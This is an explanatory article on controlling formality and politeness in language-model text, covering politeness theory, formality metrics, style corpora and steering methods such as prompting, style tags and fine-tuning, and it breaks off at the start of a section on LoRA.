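# Controlling Formality and Politeness in AI-Generated Text, and How Style Control Is Misused

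## What formality and politeness are, and why people want to control them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. The same model can write a legal notice, a message to a friend or a limerick. Style control means choosing how a text is written, such as how formal, polite or funny it is, while keeping its message the same. Steering is any method of moving a model's output toward the chosen style, whether through instructions in a prompt, further training or changes to the model's internal numbers while it writes.

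People often confuse formality with politeness because the two tend to occur together. Here is one request to a colleague, written four ways:

- Formal and polite: "I would be grateful if you could send me the sales figures by Friday."
- Casual and polite: "Hey, any chance you could get me the sales numbers by Friday? You're a lifesaver."
- Formal and rude: "You will submit the sales figures by Friday. I trust that even you can manage this."
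- Humorous: "The sales figures have been missing so long that I've put their photo on a milk carton. Could you send them home by Friday?"

All four versions ask for the same thing by the same day. The "I would be grateful" and "You will submit" versions both use complete sentences and careful vocabulary, but only "I would be grateful" spares the colleague's feelings. The "Hey" version is just as considerate, but casual. Any of these versions could include humor, since a joke can be formal or casual, kind or cruel. In the rude version, "Even you" also tells the colleague what the writer thinks of him, which arguably adds new information and so changes the message slightly.

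### Register, style and style transfer

Linguists separate register from style. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as a legal letter or a chat between friends. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) summarizes the linguistic usage of "style" as the language habits of one person, such as Shakespeare, or of a group of people in some period. The features of a register have a function. Recipes, for example, are full of commands because the reader is following steps, and a cook who writes recipes this way will write quite differently to her bank.

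Formality is how closely a text follows the careful, explicit and standard usage that people expect in official or socially distant settings. It depends on the situation, so Yang and Carpuat place it closer to register than to style. Politeness is wording that protects the listener's self-respect and freedom from imposition.

Computer scientists use "style" more loosely, for almost any quality of a text that can vary. Mukherjee and Dušek (2026) explain in *Text Style Transfer* that, in practice, a style is whatever label a collection of example texts carries. Turning "The kid is freaking out" into "That child is distressed" changes the formality and keeps the facts. Turning "The food is tasteless" into "The food is delicious" also counts as a style change in this literature, although it reverses the meaning. Even politeness examples can change the meaning slightly. Mukherjee and Dušek's polite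 version of "Shut up! the video is starting!" is "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly", which moves the start of the video from now to soon.

Style transfer means rewriting an existing text in another style while keeping its meaning. In Mukherjee and Dušek's notation, the system turns a text *x* in style *S* into a new text in a different style *S′* with the same style-independent content. In style-controlled generation, the user asks for a new text in a given style, such as a polite refusal letter, and there is no original to rewrite. Someone judging a rewrite can compare it with the original to see what was lost, but can check a newly generated letter only against the instruction.

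### Face and the weight of a request

The best-known theory of politeness comes from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which compares English with Tamil, a language of south India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Brown and Levinson found that speakers of all three soften their words in strikingly similar ways. They explained this with the concept of face, the public self-image that every person wants to maintain. Positive face is the desire to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the desire to act without being imposed on. ("Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here.) Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the listener to do something.

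Speakers handle the threat in several ways. They can simply say the thing. They can use positive politeness, which affirms the listener through compliments, friendliness or signs of common ground. They can use negative politeness, which reduces the imposition through hedges, apologies and indirect questions. They can drop a hint and let the listener work it out. Or they can keep quiet. Brown and Levinson's claim is that the choice depends on how weighty the act is, and they express the weight as a sum:

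*W* = *D*(*S*,*H*) + *P*(*H*,*S*) + *R*

*S* is the speaker and *H* the hearer. *D* is the social distance between them, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition, as the speaker's culture ranks it. Brown and Levinson offered the sum as an approximation (Abbaschian, 2026, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*).

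Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997), in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, put numbers into the formula to give computer characters different ways of speaking. They scored each of the three quantities up to 50 and assigned a strategy to each range of the total. Their running example is a scene from *Casablanca* in which a customer orders two glasses of Cointreau.

| Total weight | Strategy | The order in that manner |
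|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Direct | "Bring us two cointreaux." |
| 51–80 | Positive politeness | "You'd like to bring us two cointreaux, wouldn't you?" |
| 81–120 | Negative politeness | "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux would you?" |
| 121–150 | Hint | "We don't have two cointreaux, yet." |

If the customer and the waiter are old friends, the distance might be 4 and the waiter's power 0. Walker and colleagues gave every request for action an imposition of 45, so the total is 49 and the customer orders directly. They chose these values only to illustrate the method. They acknowledged that the imposition should depend on what the speaker wants, but their program gives a request for a pen the same imposition as a request for a loan.

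With that repair, the formula gives sensible results. Suppose an office worker approaches a colleague from another department, with a distance of 20 and a power of 20. Borrowing a pen is a tiny imposition, say 5, so the total is 45 and "Lend me your pen for a second" will do. Asking the same colleague to take over a Saturday shift might rate 45. That brings the total to 85, and the worker is more likely to write, "I know this is a lot to ask, and please say no if it doesn't suit you, but could you possibly cover my shift on Saturday?" If the only person who can help is the distant and intimidating head of the department (distance 35, power 50), the total is 130, and the worker may only hint at the request by mentioning within earshot that his sister is getting married on Saturday.

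The theory also explains why politeness and formality overlap but are not the same. Negative politeness keeps a respectful distance and so tends to sound formal, while positive politeness closes the distance and tends to sound casual. Brown and Levinson meant their term to cover both "polite friendliness and polite formality", so telling a model to "be polite" doesn't specify which kind to use. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) the same scenes, in which one character comments on another's performance. Human judges preferred the models' comments in 66% of the comparisons. But the models relied heavily on hedging and indirectness, even where people chose warmth, and Zhao and Hawkins warn that readers may take this as coldness or insincerity. *Language as Trait,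 Politeness as Strategy* (2026) varied the politeness of AI players in a game of hidden roles and, partly on Zhao and Hawkins's advice, had people check both the strategy and the meaning of the wording.

The quantities in the sum are harder to define than they look. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, compared the studies that followed Brown and Levinson and found that researchers had used "distance" in at least six senses. Some meant how often two people meet, while others included whether they like each other. Rivals who have worked together for twenty years would be close in the first sense but not necessarily in the second. Spencer-Oatey had also found that British and Chinese tutors and postgraduates hold different views of how much power and distance their relationship normally involves. An instruction such as "write as a student to a tutor" therefore does not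 fix one level of politeness unless the model also knows which country the university is in.

Critics have also questioned whether the theory is universal, arguing that its stress on individual freedom suits Western societies best. Another gap concerns rudeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of how polite and rude prompts affect language models, supplements Brown and Levinson's theory with Jonathan Culpeper's impoliteness theory, which treats rudeness as a strategy in its own right. That seems correct for the sales figures example. The writer of "I trust that even you can manage this" chose the words to sting, which goes beyond leaving the softening out of a request.

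### Politeness in grammar

English speakers can call anyone "you" and leave the relationship vague, but French speakers have to choose between the familiar *tu* and the polite *vous*, and German speakers between *du* and *Sie*. Helmbrecht surveyed 207 languages for *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures. He found 136 with no such distinction in the pronoun for "you", 49 with two levels and 15 with more than two. In the other seven, which include Japanese, speakers mostly avoid the pronoun in polite address and use titles or kinship terms instead. Japanese speakers also mark respect through honorific forms of verbs and nouns. Helmbrecht's sample leans toward Europe and Asia, and in a more balanced subset about three quarters of the languages have no polite pronoun.

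The concept of face plausibly explains where such forms come from. *Vous* was first a plural, and addressing one person as though he were several makes the reference less direct. But face does not determine how each language uses these forms. French speakers say *vous* to a new mother-in-law, while German speakers say *du*. Russian speakers can switch to the familiar form and back within a relationship, whereas two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot return to *Sie*. A system that translates "Could you help me?" into any of these languages has to choose a level of politeness, even though the English sentence may not indicate which one is right.

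### Writing habits as evidence of authorship

Writers adapt to the situation, but they also carry habits from one situation to the next. Stylometry measures those habits, often to infer who wrote a text. Some of the most useful evidence comes from function words such as "the", "of" and "you". These words carry little meaning of their own and appear in texts on every topic, so how often a person uses them can reveal something about the person and relatively little about the subject. One of the simpler methods tested in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) turns each text into a list of numbers by counting 390 function words and 69 short phrases such as "instead of".

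Authorship verification means deciding whether the author of some known texts also wrote a disputed one. A common modern approach uses a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize a text's writing style. The network learns to produce similar lists for texts by the same author and dissimilar lists for texts by different authors. An analyst can then compare two new texts by measuring how closely their embeddings point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). A high value suggests that the same person wrote both texts.

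A network trained to tell writers apart can rely on topic instead of style, for example if one person writes only about football and another only about cooking. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how Wegmann and colleagues used the conversation or forum that a text came from as a stand-in for its topic. They could then make the network distinguish between people who were discussing the same thing, which made the embeddings less dependent on content. Whether style and content can ever be fully separated remains an open question, according to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025).

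Rivera Soto and colleagues ran 40 models on 96 datasets and found no embedding that was best at everything. In one group of tests, which measured how well a model can tell whether two texts share a label, such as the same author, the leading style embeddings averaged about 73 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Function-word counts averaged about 61. A single comparison like this is a clue to authorship but far from proof. It is also hard to explain to a court, a complaint about stylometry made by the linguist Jack Grieve, whom Yang and Carpuat cite. Grieve argued that "authors write in subtly different registers". If he is right, a tool that changes a text's register also disturbs the evidence of who wrote it, whether or not the user intends this.

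### Ordinary uses and misuses

Most reasons for controlling style are ordinary. Office workers soften blunt emails or make casual ones more formal, and Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot now have style buttons for this. Companies want their customer service chatbots to stay polite to angry customers. Translators need to address people with the right level of formality. Mukherjee and Dušek mention two other uses, rewriting medical jargon for patients and toning down abusive comments.

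A text's wording can also change what readers do with it. Abbaschian describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a minister reads an AI-written summary of a letter and concludes that the matter is urgent because the summary contains no hedges. The letter did contain hedges, but the AI left them out.

Another legitimate use is protecting anonymity. Authorship obfuscation, which means rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify, can help a whistleblower who fears retaliation from an employer. It can also help someone who sends threats avoid being identified.

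Mukherjee and Dušek warn mainly about hateful text, since a method that removes abuse can also add it. Other misuses concern the writer's identity. People can hide who wrote a text to escape responsibility for it. They can also use a model to impersonate a particular person or a member of a particular group. An email that imitates a manager's style may persuade an employee to send money. A stranger may write in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, to pass as a Black participant in a political argument. Even if every factual statement in the post were true, readers would be wrong about who wrote it.

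## Defining the target register and choosing examples

Editors may interpret an instruction to make an email "more formal" differently. One might fix the spelling and change "don't" to "do not", while another might replace "Hi Sam" with "Dear Mr. Okafor" and rewrite every sentence. Training a model to follow the instruction, or checking whether it did, requires a more definite target. Some researchers have tried formulas that count features of a text. Others have built corpora, or large collections of texts, and asked people to rewrite or rate the texts.

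### A formula for formality

Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) present an influential formula in *Formality of Language*. They distinguish surface formality, attention to form for the sake of convention, from deep formality, the effort to avoid ambiguity. Their example of an informal sentence is "I'll see him tomorrow", which makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom and on what day. "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" is clear without that context.

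Some kinds of word depend on context more than others. Heylighen and Dewaele add up the kinds that can usually stand on their own and subtract the kinds that usually can't:

*F* = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each quantity is a percentage of the words in the text. Verbs count as context-dependent because their tense refers to a particular time. The formula neither adds nor subtracts conjunctions such as "and". Adding 100 and halving the result keeps the score between 0 and 100.

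"I'll see him tomorrow" has five words if "I'll" counts as two. Two are pronouns (40%), two are verbs (40%) and one is an adverb (20%), so *F* = (0 − 40 − 40 − 20 + 100) / 2 = 0. The ten words in the sentence about Karen Jones are five nouns (50%), one preposition (10%), two verbs (20%) and two numbers, which the formula leaves out. Its score is (50 + 10 − 20 + 100) / 2 = 70. Counting the numbers as nouns would raise it to 80.

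The formula gets this pair in the right order, but it is easy to find one it gets wrong. "I regret that we must decline" scores only 8, because it consists of pronouns, verbs and a conjunction. "The doc eyeballed the kid" scores 80, because four of its five words are nouns or articles. The formula ignores slang, spelling and punctuation, so "Teh doc eyeballed teh kid!!!!" would also score 80, as long as the program recognized "teh" as an article.

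Heylighen and Dewaele suggest applying the formula to at least a few hundred words and comparing scores only within one language. They intended its use on single sentences only as an illustration. On large samples of Dutch, the formula gave about 39 to 44 for speech, 52 for novels and 68 for newspapers, roughly the order most people would expect.

But people who rewrite emails often work on one sentence at a time. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (Lahiri, 2015) compared the formula with human formality ratings of 7,032 sentences from blogs, news sites and online forums. Five people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The correlation between their average rating and *F* was 0.34, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically and 0 that they were unrelated. For forum sentences it was 0.07. Word count alone matched the ratings better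 than *F* did, with a correlation of 0.55.

### Learning from rewritten sentences

People can often recognize formal writing without being able to define it. A corpus of paired sentences uses this ability by recording what people change when asked to be formal. Rao and Tetreault (2018) introduced one such corpus, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*. It contains about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal English sentences.

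The informal sentences came from Yahoo Answers, a website where people answered each other's questions. Rao and Tetreault removed questions, sentences with web links, and sentences shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. They then used a classifier, a program that assigns labels or scores to texts, to find the informal sentences. Two sections, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, had the most. They took 53,000 informal sentences from each section and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write one formal version of each sentence.

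The workers received detailed instructions and examples. Briakou, Lu and colleagues (2021) later used a similar procedure for other languages in *Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL*. They instructed workers to make each sentence formal without changing its meaning or guessing at missing context. For "Wow, I am very dumb in my observation skills", Briakou and colleagues approved "I do not have good observation skills" but rejected "I am very unintelligent and I don't have good observation skills" because the meaning had changed. This seems debatable, since the approved version also changes the meaning by leaving out how harshly the writer judges himself.

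Four experts, including Rao and Tetreault, reviewed the rewrites in GYAFC to control quality. They rejected poor ones, explained why, and eventually blocked workers who kept making mistakes. For the sentences used to adjust and test models, they chose 85 workers who had each done more than 100 rewrites without a rejection. These workers wrote four formal versions of every sentence, because there is usually more than one good way to rewrite a sentence.

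Rao and Tetreault also examined a sample of the rewrites and found paraphrases in 47%, changes to capitalization in 46% and changes to punctuation in 40%. Workers deleted fillers such as "well" in 26% and expanded contractions in 12%. Many of the results are sensible, such as "He is very attractive" for "he iss wayyyy hottt". Others change the meaning. "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" became "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program", which is much less enthusiastic. One worker turned "it would be me singing operah" into "It would be a singing opera."

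The formal sentences in GYAFC are not very formal. Rao and Tetreault had people rate 500 test sentences from the entertainment section on a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). The originals averaged −1.23 and the formal versions 0.38, which is closer to "neutral" than to "somewhat formal". A model trained on GYAFC therefore learns mainly to turn sloppy writing into ordinary writing. It would probably need other examples to learn how to write a legal letter.

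Rewriting formal text as informal is an even vaguer task. Rao and Tetreault found that informal rewrites of the same sentence varied more, since there are many more ways to make a sentence casual than formal.

### Rating politeness

For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate existing texts instead of rewriting them. The resulting Stanford Politeness Corpus contains 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Five people living in the United States rated each request. They imagined that a co-worker had emailed it to them, and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

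Some raters are more generous than others, so Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues adjusted each rater's scores. They subtracted the rater's average and divided by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose one rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20. A score of 80 from the first and a score of 60 from the second both become 1. The final politeness score of a request is the average of its five adjusted ratings.

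These scores capture distinctions that a list of polite words would miss. Wikipedia requests with "please" mid-sentence, as in "Could you please say more", averaged 0.49, where 0 is typical, while those with "please" at the start of a sentence, as in "Please do not remove warnings", averaged −0.30.

The raters agreed much less about requests in the middle of the range. All five raters chose the same side of the slider for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on only the top and bottom quarters. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) uses the same selection and labels the two groups "polite" and "rude". "Rude" is probably too strong for much of the bottom quarter,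 since direct questions that few people would find insulting, such as "What is your native language?", scored below average.

Two classes are convenient for training a classifier but do not suit a user who wants an email to sound slightly more polite. Most office emails presumably fall in the middle, which these classifiers are never trained on. A graded scale records the degrees in between and can also make rating easier. Lahiri reports that in an earlier study with Xiaofei Lu, two linguistics students agreed substantially better about formality on a five-point scale than when choosing between two labels. It is usually better to collect graded ratings from several people and simplify them later if necessary, since nobody can recover the degrees from a corpus with only two labels.

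### Rudeness and humor

Having more than two labels does not by itself create a scale. The PLUM corpus, released with *No Universal Courtesy*, contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five "levels" of politeness:

| Label | English example |
|---|---|
| Positive politeness | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" |
| Negative politeness | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain [it]?" |
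| Positive impoliteness | "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." |
| Negative impoliteness | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." |
| Direct ("bald-on-record") | "Explain quantum entanglement." |

A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers of each language revised them. They agreed well on each prompt's label (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the labels describe different strategies more than different degrees of politeness. The plain command comes last in the list, although it is surely less rude than telling someone they probably don't understand the subject. The example of positive politeness is also questionable, because Brown and Levinson treat indirect questions like "Could you" as negative politeness. Anyone who needs degrees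 of politeness would have to ask raters to score or rank the prompts.

PLUM is also a small corpus of rudeness, with 200 impolite prompts in each language. The annotators kept these to realistic everyday rudeness and excluded slurs and hate speech. For Hindi and Spanish, they checked that the wording was culturally plausible instead of translating English insults. *No Universal Courtesy* tests how a user's politeness affects the quality of a model's answers, not whether a model can write politely or rudely on request.

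Humor is harder to separate from a text's message. In 2019, Nabil Hossain, John Krumm and Michael Gamon released Humicroedit, a corpus of about 15,000 news headlines that people had tried to make funny by changing one word. Judges rated the results from 0 to 3. One edit changed "President Vows to Cut Taxes" to "President Vows to Cut Hair". The joke changes the headline's meaning, so the corpus is useful for studying what makes people laugh but not for teaching a model to report a tax cut humorously. That would take examples like the milk-carton request for the missing sales figures, where the joke leaves the request and the deadline intact.

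### Formality in several languages

Briakou and colleagues' XFORMAL corpus extends the GYAFC method to Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. It has 1,000 informal sentences in each language, with four formal versions of each. Native speakers checked 200 rewrites per language and found fewer than 10% of them poor on average. The edits were broadly similar to those in English, but the English rewriters deleted fillers more often, for example, and the Brazilians spent more of their effort writing out abbreviations.

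One of the Italian pairs shows how much the meaning of "formal" depends on the corpus. The informal sentence is "in bocca al lupo!" (literally "in the wolf's mouth"), an idiom for "good luck". The formal version is "Ti rivolgo un sincero augurio!" ("I send you a sincere wish!"). It drops the idiom but uses *ti*, the familiar form of "you", which an Italian would not normally use in a letter to a bank manager.

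*CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) presents a corpus for training and testing translation systems in six languages, in which each English sentence has a formal and an informal translation. The corpus also marks the phrases that make each translation formal or informal (*FAME-MT Dataset*, 2024). In German, "Can you help me?" could become "Können Sie mir helfen?" or "Kannst du mir helfen?", and a program can check which form of address a system has used. This is much more precise than asking whether a sentence sounds formal. However, the check does not work for a translation that contains neither form, and it would count a letter full of slang as formal if the letter used *Sie* throughout.

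"Formal" can mean different things in different languages. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (2023) treats contractions, abbreviations and colloquial expressions as signs of informal English. For Spanish sentences that address someone, it relies on the choice between the familiar *tú* and the polite *usted*. French scholars typically distinguish three levels, *soutenu*, *courant* and *familier*, so anyone building a corpus with two classes has to decide where to put *courant*.

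The same situation can also call for different registers in different languages. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) describes a test of the language model Gemma-3-27B on CoCoA-MT. In translations for online forums, the model applied different norms of formality to different languages, so no single label, such as "informal", was correct for all of them.

Translating an English corpus is cheaper than building a new one, but translation can change the style. Briakou and colleagues machine-translated English sentences into each of their three languages and back again. Formal sentences stayed about as formal, while informal ones became more formal, usually by less than one point on a seven-point scale. A sentence labelled "very informal" in a translated corpus may therefore no longer be very informal.

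### Choosing examples for a particular purpose

Paired sentences show a model what to change and what to leave alone, but collecting them costs money. Briakou and colleagues paid $0.10 per rewrite, or about $1,200 for 12,000 rewrites, before adding bonuses to bring workers' pay above $10 an hour. Unpaired texts, such as a folder of contracts and another of chat messages, are much cheaper to collect. But contracts and chats differ in topic as well as style, so a model may learn that formal writing is about tenants and deposits. Briakou and colleagues note that critics have faulted several methods that learn from unpaired texts for preserving content poorly. Pairs seem worth the cost when the facts matter, as in a medical letter, while unpaired texts may be good enough for a model that writes new advertisements.

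The choice of raters also affects the target. Lahiri gave raters minimal instructions to learn what they themselves considered formal. Briakou and colleagues required raters to pass a test in which any rating more than one point from the expected answer counted as wrong. This test removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers. When it does, high agreement among the remaining raters is partly a result of the selection. The Stanford raters all lived in the United States, so their scores are weak evidence of how a request would sound in Delhi or Madrid. A narrow group of raters can also build racial bias into automated ratings of professional tone.

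The right level of formality depends on the occasion. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (2026) proposes using a text's linguistic features to estimate how formal it is, and separately using the situation and the participants' relationship to estimate how formal readers would expect it to be. The difference between the two estimates shows whether the text is too formal or too casual. The acceptable range does not have to be symmetrical. A funeral home might accept letters that are somewhat too formal but none that are even slightly too casual.

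None of these corpora would be enough for a German insurance company that wants a model to write polite emails to customers. GYAFC is in English and mostly teaches models to tidy up forum posts. CoCoA-MT could help the model use *Sie* consistently, but not write a tactful refusal. The company would probably do better to collect a few hundred of its own emails, ask several German customers to rate how formal and how polite each one is, and have experienced staff rewrite the worst ones.

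## Steering a model toward a register

The German insurance company could get its polite emails in several ways, depending on how much access it has to a model. Anyone with a chat window can write instructions and paste in examples. Training requires either the model's weights (the numbers learned from its training data) or a provider that sells training as a service. To influence the choice of each word, a programmer needs the model's probabilities for possible next words, and many commercial services reveal few or none of these. Only someone who can run the model and see its internal state can change that state.

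### Instructions and examples

Prompting takes the fewest resources and is the easiest method to change. It can work even on a system that accepts no instructions. Google Translate takes only a text and a choice of languages, but *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022) describes how adding "Your majesty:" before a text could change the pronoun in the translation from the informal *tu* to the formal one. The researchers then deleted the translated phrase. The trick presumably works because people rarely address a monarch as *tu* in the texts the system learned from.

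Chat models can follow a direct request, but "make this more formal" is vague, as it would be for a human editor. It usually helps to name the reader and the occasion, such as a reply to a customer whose claim the company has to reject. The degree of formality is harder to specify. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* that changing "positive" to "very positive" in a prompt shifts the style by a step whose size the user cannot choose.

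People who recognize a style but can't describe it can give the model a sample to imitate. Yang and Carpuat found that a small model usually kept the meaning better if it described the sample's linguistic features before rewriting anything. Their method, based on register analysis, has three steps:

1. The model analyzes the sample using the register dimensions of Douglas Biber, a linguist who counts features such as first-person pronouns and past-tense verbs and works out which ones tend to occur together.
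2. The model condenses the analysis into a list of adjectives, such as "conversational" or "technical".
3. The model rewrites the original text to fit the adjectives.

In the contrastive version of the method, the model also receives the original text in step 1 and describes how the sample differs from it. Yang and Carpuat chose Biber's framework partly because it is widely available online, so models have probably been trained on many such analyses.

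They tested both versions on GYAFC with Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Each sample consisted of 16 unrelated formal or informal sentences from the corpus. They also tested a one-line prompt and an earlier method, STYLL. In STYLL, the model paraphrases the text neutrally, lists adjectives that describe the sample without using any framework, and then rewrites the paraphrase to match those adjectives. The table gives the results for the entertainment sentences. Accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the requested class. The meaning score, from 0 to 1, estimates whether the original and the rewrite imply each other.

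| Method | Accuracy, to formal | Meaning, to formal | Accuracy, to informal | Meaning, to informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 48% | 0.38 | 87% | 0.36 |
| STYLL | 55% | 0.28 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Register analysis | 35% | 0.58 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Contrastive register analysis | 89% | 0.55 | 48% | 0.54 |
| Human rewrites | 92% | 0.88 | 83% | 0.79 |

The contrastive version was by far the best at making sentences formal, but the plain version was better at making them informal. Yang and Carpuat suspect that this is because GYAFC's "formal" sentences are formal only compared with the originals. A model that sees them alone may describe them as "informal" and make its rewrite informal too. The informal samples are full of slang and abbreviations, so the model can recognize their style without a comparison. Showing the model both texts should therefore help when a sample is only slightly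 more formal than the original.

The one-line prompt's 87% is misleading. Its rewrites shared far more words with the sample than those from register analysis did (an overlap score of 0.31 against 0.09), so some of them probably counted as informal because they contained slang copied from the sample. STYLL's problem was that it added content, which is easier to see in a related test on Reddit posts. Its most frequent adjective there was "sarcastic", and a model told to be sarcastic tends to add things. When one post said that a soccer club would not sell a player even for €100 million, STYLL's rewrites added that he was a "legend" and the "glue" of the team.

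Even the best meaning scores were well below the human rewriters' scores. A larger model may do better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama preserved meaning better on the Reddit posts, but it did not consistently imitate the style more closely. Today's commercial models are much larger still and may not need the extra steps, which triple the number of requests.

### Training on sentence pairs

A company that sends thousands of similar letters may prefer to build the style into the model. The most direct way is to train it on pairs. The model receives an informal sentence *x*, and training adjusts the weights to make the human rewrite *y* as probable as possible. Over the whole corpus, it maximizes the sum

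Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*)

Suppose the model receives "Gotta see both sides of the story" and assigns a very low probability to the human rewrite, "You have to consider both sides of the story". Training changes the weights slightly to raise that probability, and after thousands of pairs the model also changes "gotta" in sentences that weren't in its training data.

Training on pairs generally preserves meaning well. Liu, Wang and Okazaki (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Formality Style Transfer with Consistency Training*, trained T5-Large on about 52,000 pairs from each section of GYAFC. A classifier judged 90% of its rewrites of entertainment sentences to be formal. On a scale from 0 to 2, two people gave a sample of the rewrites an average of 1.86 for keeping the meaning. The main drawback is that the model learns only the change the pairs contain, so the insurance company would need pairs of its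 own.

### Style tags

One model can learn several styles if each training example carries a label. *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) applied this idea to politeness. Without a label, a translation system may produce the wrong form of address, even when the user knows which one is right. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) explains how a commercial translation company adopted the solution. During training, a program checks whether each translation is polite and adds a matching tag to the source sentence. The system learns to associate the polite tag with polite forms, so a user can request a polite translation by adding that tag.

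In a small English–Korean test ten years ago, SYSTRAN reported that 70 to 80% of the translations had the requested politeness, although the figure for the formal setting was 68% (30 of 44). The meaning was exactly the same across the politeness settings for 43 of 50 sentences.

Tagging is easy when a program can look for *du* or *Sie*, but general formality has no such marker. In *Multi-Task Neural Models for Translating Between Styles Within and Across Languages* (2018), Xing Niu, Sudha Rao and Marine Carpuat solved this by comparing English sentences with the two halves of GYAFC. They used one language model of formal English and one of informal English, and calculated

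*CED*(*s*) = *H*formal(*s*) − *H*informal(*s*)

*H* is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the sentence *s*. If the formal model scores 4 on a sentence and the informal model scores 6, the difference is −2, so the sentence is closer to formal English. Niu and colleagues ranked the English half of a French–English corpus by this difference, selected the most formal and most informal sentences, and attached the tags to their French originals.

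Tags are easy to use once training is over, but they offer only the settings in the training data. A system with a formal tag and an informal tag cannot write something in between on request. It also learns any mistakes in the labels.

### Training on unpaired text

Semi-supervised training combines a limited number of pairs with a larger amount of unpaired text, which is easier to obtain. For *Formality Style Transfer with Hybrid Textual Annotations*, Xu, Ge and Wei (2019) trained a classifier on GYAFC and ran it on other sentences from Yahoo Answers. They kept only the sentences it labelled with more than 99.5% confidence, about 1.1 million formal and 350,000 informal.

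They then trained a single rewriting model in both directions, using a tag to indicate the direction. The unpaired sentences had no human rewrites to imitate, so the classifier provided the feedback. If the model rewrote an informal sentence and the classifier still labeled the result informal, training adjusted the model's weights.

With this training alone, a model could get an excellent formality score by turning every sentence into "I would be most grateful for your assistance", regardless of what the original was about. Xu and colleagues addressed this with two further training goals. A sentence that already has the requested style should come back unchanged, and a sentence that the model makes formal and then informal again should return to its original wording. The stock reply fails the second goal because nothing in it shows that the original was about a punk band.

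Liu and colleagues first trained a model on pairs of informal and formal sentences, then had it write formal versions of informal sentences that had none. They added spelling mistakes to these informal sentences and trained the model to produce the same formal versions from the misspelled text. This taught the model to handle messier writing without new human rewrites. Adding misspellings worked better than translating the sentences into another language and back, which usually changed them too much.

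They also varied the number of pairs. The table shows the results for entertainment sentences, with and without 200,000 unpaired sentences. "Overlap" is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the wording matches human rewrites.

| Pairs | Accuracy, pairs only | Accuracy, with unpaired text | Overlap, pairs only | Overlap, with unpaired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 83% | 60 | 64 |
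| 1,000 | 83% | 86% | 70 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 87% | 75 | 76 |
| 20,000 | 91% | 92% | 77 | 77 |
| 52,595 | 90% | 95% | 77 | 79 |

The unpaired text helped most when there were only 100 pairs. Most companies will probably find it more useful that 1,000 pairs achieved much of what 52,595 did. At the $0.10 per rewrite that Briakou and colleagues paid, 1,000 pairs would cost $100 before bonuses. Xu and colleagues found that copying the informal sentence unchanged already scores about 50, so the overlap scores are less impressive than they look.

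The model with the highest accuracy also made heavier edits. It changed "I like natural / real girls, I don't like fake looking prissy drama queens" to "I like natural looking girls, not pretentious drama queens." This rewrite drops "real" and reduces "natural" to a matter of appearance. The model trained only on pairs kept "natural, real girls".

### Small add-on weights

Retraining all of a large model's weights is expensive, and the company would have to store a complete copy of the model for each style. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids both problems. It leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to them:

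*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

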